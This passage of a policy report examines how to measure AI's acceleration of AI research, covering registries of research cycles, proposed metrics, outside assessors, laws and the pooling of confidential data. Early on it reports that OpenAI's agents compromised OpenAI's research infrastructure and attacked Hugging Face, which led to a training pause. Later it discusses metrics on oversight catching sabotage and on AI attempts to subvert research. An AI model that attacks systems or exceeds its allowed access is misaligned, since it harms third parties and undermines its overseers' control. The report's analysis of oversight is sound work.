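Staff also blamed the organisation for the delays. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* cites layers of stakeholders and overlapping coding projects in several divisions. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees said that poor morale was contributing. Unhappy employees, especially those who have left, may overstate these problems, but the discarded candidates suggest that the delays were at least partly technical.

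AI's part in the failure is unclear. The flagship fell behind schedule despite heavy use of AI, but former employees complained that AI was used too little, and by their account more might have helped. According to 杨, Google at first restricted staff from using Gemini to write or analyse code because it feared proprietary code would leak into training data, and some engineers believed people should write code themselves.

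Google's smaller Flash models did much better over the same months, while progress on Pro appeared to stall. Google released four Flash models between May and early September, and said that long-running loops of AI agents had helped refine the last of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shao reports that Flash takes less computing power to modify than Pro, so several teams can test different approaches at once. This fits the idea that AI helps most where experiments need little computing power. But Google also had commercial reasons to favour Flash, since demand was growing and computing power was short, so the contrast can't be credited to AI alone.

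### OpenAI's interrupted summer

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It restored the service with significant restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company linked the pause to a cyberattack its agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other research continued, and some paused work resumed under stronger controls. Most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August were meant to test the new safety and security measures.

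On 7 August, the company separately restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that the other models were using about three times as many chips as the Astra class before the restriction, so the total chip allocation in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. The loss to research was probably larger, because researchers had presumably already put the chips to their best use. OpenAI does not estimate how valuable the replacement work was.

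Counting such a pause as slow research would understate AI's effect. Suppose a laboratory's index normally rises by one point a month, and AI makes its research 10% faster. It should gain 6.6 points in six months. If everything stops for two weeks, it gains about 6.05, and an analyst who doesn't know about the pause will see almost no acceleration. Removing the two weeks from the calendar can be just as misleading. If researchers switched to other work that was equally useful, the laboratory would still gain 6.6 points, and dividing by 5.5 months would make research look 20% faster instead of 10%. OpenAI's case lies between these extremes, so the right adjustment depends on where the chips went.

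Because AI agents caused the pause, the two weeks of lost training reduce what a laboratory gains from agents over a year, though they don't show how quickly researchers work when they can work. An analyst needs the pause recorded as a separate event to count it in the yearly gain and leave it out of estimates of working speed.

Companies could abuse such a category by describing a disappointing run as a safety delay. OpenAI's interruption is fairly easy to classify because it has dates, a trigger and a visible change in chip use, although OpenAI is the only source for all three. The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro is harder to classify. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the company was testing the model with partners and talking to the US government about model testing. Those talks may have added to the delay, even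 if weak coding was the main problem.

### Why companies keep failures quiet

Competitors can learn from a failed experiment which ideas to avoid, so publishing it gives away something the company paid for. Bad news can also be expensive. Google's shares were down 4.7% on the day Bloomberg reported the Gemini delay, according to 杨. And many projects have no clear end at which anyone would announce a failure. Meta's teams, for example, stopped testing Behemoth. METR, which has no models to sell, did report publicly that its follow-up trial on developers had broken down.

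METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it said the model had helped train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page safety documentation doesn't mention this. Even if the claim is right, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar attempts saved no time.

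The same problem affects AI-written papers that pass peer review. A company can submit many papers and report only the ones that conferences accept. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. One team disclosed that it had submitted three papers in total by a system called AI Scientist-v2 to a 2025 workshop, and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

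Medicine had a related problem with clinical trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to declare their main outcome before they knew the results.

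Because the two groups divide at the same date, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin say only that registration "may have contributed". They ruled out tougher comparisons for new treatments, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because trials this large are nearly always published.

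Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the declared one. Without registration, researchers might have reported almost half of these trials as successes by choosing the outcome afterwards. AI companies can still do this today. If a research cycle produces more code, more experiments and more hours of agent work but no better model, the company can report only those increases.

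## What a common dataset would have to contain

A common dataset should consist of records of research cycles that laboratories register before they begin, with the same fields and definitions at every company. If a laboratory has written down its aim at the start, it can't later swap its measure of success for a more flattering one. Nobody has built such a dataset for AI research, but researchers have proposed many of the measurements it would need, and a small open laboratory has tried registration on its own work.

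### Registering a research cycle

Marin, which builds language models in public, logs all its experiments on the code-sharing site GitHub, including its mistakes. In the spring of 2026 it also published a prediction before a large training run. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model's loss was lower. Registration evidently doesn't prevent research, though it is easier for Marin than it would be for a company with secrets to protect.

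Marin's hand-edited *Selected Experiment Reports* gives conclusions for many experiments, such as which tokenizer worked best, but it covers only experiments with at least one run or report, so it omits ideas that were proposed and then dropped. Plans also change. In a retrospective on a model with 8 billion parameters, Marin explains that it did not plan the training phases in advance and reacted to deadlines and new data. A registry would have to accept dated amendments while keeping the original aim visible, so that readers could judge the result against both.

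Registration achieves little if nobody has to report the result. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes linking a registry to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the outcome. A company could similarly commit to entering an outcome for every cycle it registers.

Laboratories run too many small experiments to register each one. A rule could set a minimum size, such as two weeks of one person's time or a fixed share of the month's computing power. To stop teams from splitting a project into pieces below the minimum, the computer cluster could require a registration number for every job and total the usage. This would also catch experiments that AI agents start on their own. It should be feasible, because Chan and colleagues expect leading companies already track their computing power carefully to control costs and plan ahead.

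Each entry would need twelve fields:

| Field | What the laboratory enters | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The company and the division doing the work | Comparing all staff at one company with researchers at another |
| Programme | The larger effort the cycle belongs to, such as a model generation | Counting one gain twice |
| Model architecture | The model's design and size class | Mistaking progress on small models for progress on large ones |
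| Aim | The improvement sought, and whether anyone would have tried it without AI | Treating work that AI made worthwhile as old work done faster |
| Planned measure of success | One test, a target score and a deadline | Choosing the measure afterwards |
| Computing power | Chip-hours for training, experiments and agents | Crediting AI with the effect of extra chips |
| Human hours | Time spent on each kind of task | Mistaking more staff for faster staff |
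| Agent use by task | Which models ran, for how long and at what cost | Treating all AI help as equal |
| Interventions | How often people stepped in, and for how many minutes | Counting supervised work as autonomous |
| Outcome | The result on the planned measure | Reporting only successes |
| Date and reason for stopping | Finished, failed, abandoned or paused for safety | Confusing slow research with interrupted research |
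| Gain on a shared index | Points gained, including by unreleased models | Comparing indices that use different units |

Laboratories would fill in the first five fields, along with budgets for chips and hours, before starting. The question about whether anyone would have tried the work without AI addresses a reader's complaint on Redwood Research's blog. The reader wrote that measures such as the share of work done by AI don't account for how having AI changes what work a company does.

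The last field is the hardest to fill in. Every laboratory would have to run the same tests under the same conditions, including a limit on how much text a model may write before answering, because models can score higher by writing more. Each unreleased model would also need a date, such as the day most staff could first use it. Most small projects never produce a model worth testing, so for these a laboratory could instead enter a compute multiplier and the size of the model on which it measured the gain.

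### Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They were interested in oversight as well as speed, so not all of the metrics bear on acceleration:

| Metric | Bearing on acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Indirect: what AI could do, not what it has changed |
| 2. Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Uplift on the chosen tasks |
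| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | None |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | None |
| 5. Computing power needed for a fixed performance | Direct: the pace of efficiency gains |
| 6. Staff surveys | Uplift as staff perceive it |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Indirect: whether AI helps to choose what to pursue |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Where the time that AI saves goes |
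| 9. Defects in AI-made work | A correction for poor quality in counts of output |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Only as an explanation for interruptions |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Growth in human labour |
| 12. How companies divide their computing power | Growth in chips for training, experiments and agents |
| 13. Computing power's share of research spending | Weak: it rises whenever a company buys more chips |
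| 14. What AI systems have permission to do | Background only |

Of the five metrics that Chan and colleagues list as evidence about AI progress (1, 2, 5, 6 and 11), only metric 5, which amounts to a yearly compute multiplier, measures the pace of progress. They include the tests, trials and surveys mainly to compare safety research with capabilities research, and they include headcount because good AI tools might widen the gap between strong and weak researchers.

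Efficiency can improve without the best models getting better. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% takes less compute to reach every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. The measured gain can also depend on scale. They cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A laboratory that buys more chips may therefore measure a larger gain from the same idea, and appear to be making discoveries faster when it has only tested its ideas at a larger scale.

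Explaining a change in pace also requires records of time, headcount and computing power. To record time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors a researcher's screen and uses AI to sort the activity into categories such as debugging, designing experiments and checking AI's output. It would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may object to being watched. But it would show whether people who no longer write code spend that time on research that matters, which code counts can't show.

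A common dataset should include surveys, which are cheaper. They should have the larger samples, different framing and finer response options that METR recommended to Anthropic.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

The fields for human hours and agent use both need an agreed list of tasks. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. For computer research scientists, it offers entries such as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI research, with over sixty tasks in six phases:

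- Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where resources go.
- Design: develop research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: write code and make datasets.
- Run: operate training runs, tests, hardware and the service that gives users access.
- Analyse: interpret experiments, models and other people's work.
- Communicate: share findings, feedback and decisions.

Each phase has narrower parts. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs for problems and keeping large clusters healthy and the public service stable. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It considered organising the list by stage of training, but writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

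OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases, while Anthropic applied Epoch AI's 0-to-5 automation scale to its own list of tasks, so their results can't be compared. If both companies rated the same sixty tasks on the same scale, researchers could at least compare the kinds of work that AI does at each.

OpenAI also measured each phase in tokens, which are a poor unit for high-level planning. A decision to cancel a training run takes one sentence, while new infrastructure takes thousands of lines of code, so planning would make up a tiny share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. Hours of human work and the number of decisions would be better units for that phase.

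Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that future AI systems may do research in ways that don't resemble how people do it now. A task can also disappear without anyone automating it. For example, AI systems may never need to write each other memos if they communicate in some other way.

As Chan and colleagues recognise, Amdahl's law also limits how well the share of automated tasks can measure speed. If the last of sixty tasks had been holding up all the others, automating it would raise the share only from 98% to 100%, yet progress might then speed up dramatically. The dataset therefore needs to record how long each task delays a cycle as well as who does it.

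### The indicators from the Georgetown workshop

Toner and colleagues sorted possible indicators into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. They marked which ones seemed especially valuable and which seemed especially feasible to collect now. Three met both criteria: the length of tasks that AI can complete, measurements of research progress such as compute multipliers, and researchers' own impressions.

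Toner and colleagues considered the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI valuable to measure but not as easy to collect. OpenAI has since published success rates by task length, so collecting this data is clearly possible. Two other measures they suggest would fit well in the dataset. These are the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, and the computing power spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. A company that spends scarce computing power on AI's ideas probably trusts them, and this spending is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer.

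Toner and colleagues rated the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones as easy to collect but not among the most valuable indicators. The gap deserves a higher rating for measuring acceleration, because a trend based only on public models can lag the research by many months.

### Estimating the pace without AI

Even complete records would describe only what happened with AI. An analyst also wants the pace ratio, which is a cycle's gain per month divided by the gain per month the same cycle would have made without AI. Analysts can estimate the gain without AI in several ways, but all of them can produce wrong estimates.

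The easiest baseline to obtain is the years before AI helped much. Code per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024, so those years make an unusually clean baseline for code. Progress in model capabilities is harder to compare with the past because so much else has changed. Epoch AI linked the acceleration since 2023 to reasoning models, but someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of it to AI's help. Companies also use different baseline years. In the versions that Chan and colleagues quote, Anthropic's safety policy refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, and OpenAI's refers to its researchers' position in 2024.

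Random assignment controls for such changes, since they affect both groups. Taking AI away from researchers would meet the same resistance that spoiled METR's follow-up trial, so a laboratory might give some projects a large agent budget and others a small one. Such a trial would measure the value of extra agents, not of AI as a whole. If the first $600 a day brings most of the benefit, the trial would show little difference between $600 and $2,400.

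Comparing teams that share chips introduces a subtler error. Two teams might each normally run five experiments a week. If agents let one team prepare experiments faster, it may take seven of the ten places in the queue and leave three for the other. The team with agents then appears 2.3 times as productive as the other, although the laboratory still runs ten experiments a week. Giving each team a fixed number of chips would remove this error.

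A laboratory could also give a new model to its teams in stages and compare those that have it with those still waiting. If the early teams' pace rises by 40% and the waiting teams' pace by 15%, the estimated speedup from the model is about 22%, since 1.40 / 1.15 is 1.22. But managers tend to give new tools first to enthusiastic teams, or to those whose work suits AI. Drawing lots for the order would remove that bias. A bigger obstacle is that a project can take months, and a company won't want most of its researchers to wait that long for its best model. Waiting teams may also benefit from tools that the early teams build, which would make the model's effect look smaller, or put off projects until their turn comes, which would make it look larger.

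The remaining option is to repeat old projects. A team with today's AI would tackle a problem that researchers solved years ago, using chips from that time, and an analyst would compare the hours each effort took. However, the answer may be in the model's training data, and people already know it too. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing papers that were not yet public. A second team working without AI would help to correct for what people have learned since, but not for what the model has memorised. Old projects with good records are also likely to have succeeded.

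Repeated tasks must also be judged by the original standard of success. METR (2025) gave an AI agent a few tasks from its first developer trial. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. An analyst relying on the tests alone would have counted many failures as fast successes.

Randomising agent budgets while keeping chips fixed looks like the best of these designs for ordinary projects. It can't be used for whole model generations, because a laboratory trains only a few a year. For those, the analyst has to use a baseline adjusted for chips and staff instead.

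### An invented example of selective reporting

In this invented example, twelve research cycles have pace ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1. Their mean is 1.3, so on average AI made research 30% faster. The four highest average 1.8. A laboratory that described only those four would suggest an 80% gain, even if it described each one accurately.

Milder selection also distorts the result. If the laboratory left out only the four cycles in which AI brought no speed-up, the other eight would average 1.49. Even if AI had no effect, and the ratios followed a bell curve centred on 1 with the same spread, the best four of twelve would average about 1.4.

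Knowing how many cycles a laboratory ran helps even when it withholds most of the results. If it reports only its four fastest cycles out of twelve, and these average 1.8 times the old pace, a reader can still estimate limits for the mean of all twelve. Assuming that none of the missing cycles was slower than half the old pace or faster than the slowest one reported, the true mean is between 0.93 and 1.6. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that 1.8 is too high.

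The invented list contains no cycle that failed completely. Adding two abandoned cycles with no gain, each with a ratio of zero, would lower the mean to 1.11. Weighting cycles by size would also change the mean. If the cycle with a ratio of 0.8 was a flagship training run that used half of all the chips, and the other eleven shared the rest equally, the mean weighted by chips would be only 1.07. Analysts should agree on the weights before they see the outcomes, because choosing them afterwards would give analysts another way to pick a result.

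Twelve cycles are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the mean of 1.3 would run from about 1.04 to 1.56. A randomised trial with the same scatter would need about 60 cycles, half of them with little or no AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% speed-up. A large laboratory could probably register that many projects in a year.

### Why four laboratories are not four independent observations

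Similar pace ratios at four laboratories would be weaker evidence than four independent results, because the laboratories influence each other and depend on the same chip supply. They copy each other's methods, as they did with reasoning models, and researchers who change employers take unpublished know-how with them. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, so an increase in chip production could speed up every laboratory at once. Engineers can also use a competitor's coding agent, and laboratories can train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, so one very good coding model could raise the pace at several companies.

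Similar scores are weak evidence of this dependence. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The 22-point gap between the highest, Anthropic, and the lowest, OpenAI, means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Shared methods could explain the close scores, but so could strong competition between companies that use quite different methods.

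A study of more than 1,600 job postings from six Chinese companies, described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), provides some evidence that Chinese laboratories, like American ones, don't all take the same approach.

A standard formula shows how much dependence matters. If n laboratories share a fraction ρ of the variation in their pace, they are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

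independent laboratories. For four laboratories, this is 2.5 when ρ is 0.2, 1.6 when ρ is 0.5 and about 1.2 when ρ is 0.8. More laboratories don't solve the problem. With ρ at 0.5, even a hundred would be worth slightly less than two.

Nobody knows the value of ρ, but the dataset could help estimate it. The fields for chips and agent use would show when laboratories received new hardware and whose models they used, and the aim field could record whether an idea came from inside the laboratory, from a published paper or from a new employee. Comparisons within each laboratory would help even more. If four laboratories each randomised agent budgets, a shared jump in chip supply would affect both halves of every trial and mostly cancel out. The four estimates of AI's effect would then be much closer to independent than four trend lines, though they would share a weakness if all the agents ran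 on the same model.

### When people read the same data differently

Better data may not end the argument. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid automation and people who expect a plateau can both explain away evidence against their views. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, the second group sees a lack of general intelligence, while the first blames the software around the model and expects a quick fix. When AI takes over more tasks, the first group expects the gains to build on each other, while the second thinks AI is using up the easy tasks and progress will soon stall.

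Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe the same thing in forecasting, where people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of this RAND study under the authors' direction, but its observation matches what happened at the Georgetown workshop.

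The objection is strongest when people interpret results after seeing them. It loses much of its force if each side has to say beforehand what the dataset will show. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might unfold, and each implies something that its supporters could register:

| View of automation | Prediction for the next two years | Result that would count against it |
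|---|---|---|
| Explosion: each gain speeds up the next | The pace ratio rises every six months, after allowing for chips | The ratio stays flat while agents do more and more of the work |
| Fizzle: research yields too little to keep the gains compounding | Agents do more of each cycle, but the gain per cycle falls | The gain per cycle holds steady or grows |
| Amdahl's law: tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest | A few tasks, named in advance, take up most human hours, and the ratio levels off | Hours on those tasks fall and the ratio keeps rising |
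| Expanding pie: progress keeps requiring new work from people | New kinds of task keep appearing in the records of human hours | Human hours per cycle fall and no new tasks appear |

Forecasters should attach probabilities to their predictions, so that readers can calculate how much a result should change their opinion. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that the average pace ratio will exceed 1.5 next year, and another gives 15%. The odds shift fourfold towards the first forecaster's view if it does, and about twofold towards the second's if it doesn't. After three independent results that each favour the first view fourfold, someone who began by thinking the second view nine times as likely would think the first about seven times as likely. Results from one dataset are rarely fully independent, so the real shift would be smaller.

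Registered predictions could also help with disputes about particular results. Todd listed four explanations for Anthropic's jump in the spring of 2026. The company might have caught up with its competitors, increased its training compute by an unusual amount, taught its models general skills that help on every agent benchmark, or made its researchers far more productive. Progress should slow again under the first two explanations and continue under the last two. If it continues, compute multipliers can help distinguish between the last two, because more productive researchers should find multipliers faster, including on tests unrelated to agents.

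Predictions could also test the two explanations Bot Mutiny reports for why METR's estimate is higher for Anthropic (1.9) than for all developers (1.4). If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, rerunning the old models should produce higher ones. If Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks, then on tests no developer has seen, they should beat competitors' models that have the same index score. Both explanations could be partly right, but testing a prediction for each would show which matters more.

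Sarma and colleagues suggest a different kind of advance commitment, in which certain events would require people to revise their assumptions. One example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. To trigger a revision of beliefs about speed, this event would need to be paired with a threshold for the pace ratio.

Even with this dataset, people could agree on how much AI is speeding up research today and still disagree completely about what will happen next. Someone who expects AI research to stall in 2029 and someone who expects an explosion that year may make the same predictions for 2027. As Toner and colleagues point out, when a bottleneck hasn't appeared, it is hard to know whether it doesn't exist or just hasn't started to matter.

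## Who could collect the data and what could be published

Whoever collects such a dataset will influence what it can show. Laboratories could keep publishing their own figures, or let an outside assessor in to gather them. A regulator could demand the figures by law, or a trusted body could pool confidential records and publish only totals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the measures | Who can withhold results | Whether laboratories can be compared |
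|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company reports | Each company | The company | Rarely, because definitions differ |
| Outside assessor with inside access | The assessor, within the access it is given | The company, by redacting evidence or ending the access | Yes, if several companies accept the same assessor and measures |
| Regulator with power to demand data | Lawmakers and the regulator | The regulator, which may have to protect trade secrets | Yes, among the companies it has power over |
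| Trusted body that publishes totals | The body and its members | The body withholds individual figures, and companies can refuse to join | By the body, but not by the public |

### Companies reporting on themselves

In its September account, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It hoped that publishing its own figures would encourage other companies to publish theirs and help the field agree on measurement standards.

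Such a requirement would stop a company from withholding its figures after a disappointing year, but the figures would be comparable only if it also set common definitions. If the law only required companies to report "progress toward RSI", one could report agent hours and another the share of its code that AI writes. OpenAI did not propose a set of measures for all companies, and it plans to balance its own openness against the need to protect proprietary information. Even its count of agent use is incomplete, because its researchers' tools change too quickly for it to track them all.

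### An assessor inside several companies

METR has already tried a version of the second arrangement. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. The plan addressed the risk of losing control of AI, but an assessor could collect data on the pace of research at the same time.

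METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including trends in their pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could be published. METR then wrote one public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

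The terms still gave the companies a lot of protection. Any company could leave without public disclosure until it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. These were reasonable concessions for a first attempt with four competing companies, but a study of acceleration needs the comparisons that METR avoided. Unannounced exits would also bias an estimate for the whole industry, because the company with the most embarrassing figures has the most reason to leave. METR wants clearer disclosure standards in future rounds, and tentatively planned the next one for late 2026.

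Individual companies have since offered deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-level access and named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI then signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to produce an estimate of its pace to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

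Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A similar rule on interviews would seriously restrict a study of acceleration, since interviews are one of the few ways to find out whether researchers attribute faster progress to AI, new staff or a new training method.

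The larger objection is that an assessor who depends on a company for access can't really hold it to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is weak on Gyges's main point, revocable authority, because a bank can't send its supervisors away.

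Anthropic's own rules address part of this objection, since they state that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Staffing is also solvable. Apollo plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is about two years of work for one person and roughly four times the work METR put into assessing Anthropic's acceleration. Evaluators' dependence on the company for access is harder to fix. Using several assessors helps if they all examine the same question, but a company that can choose among them may pick the friendliest.

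*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that assessors publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can tell careful assessors from lenient ones. This approach failed in METR's assessment of Anthropic because the company removed most of the evidence that outsiders would have needed.

### What the law requires

California comes closest to requiring regular reports on internal AI use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

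A company could satisfy this law without giving any figure for acceleration, because the company reports on risks and chooses how to assess them. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents every year, but this won't cover internal use. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

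The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can request documents and evaluate the models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't comply. But these duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and the act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps researchers for months before its release may therefore fall outside the rules during the period that matters most for measuring acceleration. None of these laws requires a company to report how much faster its research has become.

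The US government once came close to collecting some of the necessary records. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report their plans for training powerful models, their large computing clusters, and their safety tests and security measures. Records of computing power would have helped to distinguish progress due to better research from progress due to more chips. METR (2024) supported the proposal and noted that it would affect few organisations, if any, at the time. The department never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. In March 2025 METR asked the government to go further and measure how far the leading US developers had automated their research.

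Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator within the Commerce Department. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December, when none had become law. All three would provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, but they differ in what they would add:

| Proposal | What it would add | Use for measuring acceleration |
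|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the regulator decides to ask for |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Better evidence about models close to release, but perhaps little about research before then |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | The most direct, because enforcing a limit on growth requires measuring growth |

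The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators something like the position of bank supervisors, which would answer much of Gyges's objection. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. A US regulator would also have little power over Chinese developers that don't operate in the country, which would leave gaps in any worldwide comparison.

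### Pooling confidential records

The four arrangements can be combined. METR has proposed telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. A related METR proposal, described in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, offers several levels of disclosure. Companies could share information with government bodies, with outside researchers or through trusted intermediaries. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public.

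Chan and colleagues consider four of their metrics good candidates for such reporting: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how computing power is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power. These would help explain an acceleration, but none measures the pace of research. A data pool meant to measure that pace would also need each laboratory's overall acceleration on a shared index.

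Suppose four laboratories are now improving their models at 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 times their old pace. A trusted body collects the four figures and publishes only their average, 1.5. The public then knows that the industry has sped up by half, but cannot tell which laboratory sped up the most and learns nothing about anyone's training data, algorithms or chips.

The laboratories can work out much more, because each knows its own figure. The four figures add up to 6.0, so D can subtract its 2.0 and find that the others average 1.33. If A and D have already published their figures, B can subtract those and its own 1.3 to get C's exact figure, 1.6. This is a realistic concern because some information about the pace at Google and Anthropic is already public. If D left the pool and the other figures stayed the same, the published average would fall to 1.33, and even outsiders could calculate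 D's old figure from the two averages.

A larger pool of laboratories would hide each member's figure better. If one laboratory's figure goes from 1 to 2, the average of four laboratories rises by 0.25, but the average of 20 rises by only 0.05. The body could hide any one of 20 laboratories by blurring the average slightly. To hide one of four, it would need to blur the average by about 0.25, which could make an industry-wide acceleration of 1.25 look like no acceleration. Collecting hundreds of research cycles from the same four laboratories wouldn't solve this, because each laboratory could still subtract all of its own cycles.

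An average can also hide a large speedup at one laboratory. Four laboratories at 1.5 have the same average as one at 3 and three at 1 (no acceleration), but the second case would be much more alarming to anyone worried about a single company getting far ahead.

Holding the records would also make the body an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security.

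The laboratories could avoid creating such a target by adding up their figures without revealing them. Laboratory A would pick a secret random number, say 57, add its own figure of 1.1 and pass 58.1 to B. B, C and D would each add their figures in turn, and D would return 63.0 to A. Subtracting 57 leaves the true total of 6.0. No laboratory would see another's figure, although the two on either side of a third could work out its figure by comparing the totals they sent and received. A bigger weakness is that nobody could check the figures, so the method only makes sense if an outside assessor has verified each one first.

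### What competitors and antitrust authorities would accept

Anthropic calls information about computing power and training commercially sensitive. Cotra explains that companies worry about disclosure because researchers at AI companies read each other's papers and safety documents to learn practical methods. This is a reason to publish safety methods, but the most useful explanation of why a laboratory sped up might also show its competitors how to do the same.

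One option is to publish ratios and conclusions instead of methods. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its estimate of the acceleration and its judgement that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Neither reveals a technique. Another option is to delay publication, but a long delay would make the data less useful. If METR had waited a year, its finding might have appeared only after AI could replace the best human researchers, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. A three-month delay would have done much less harm.

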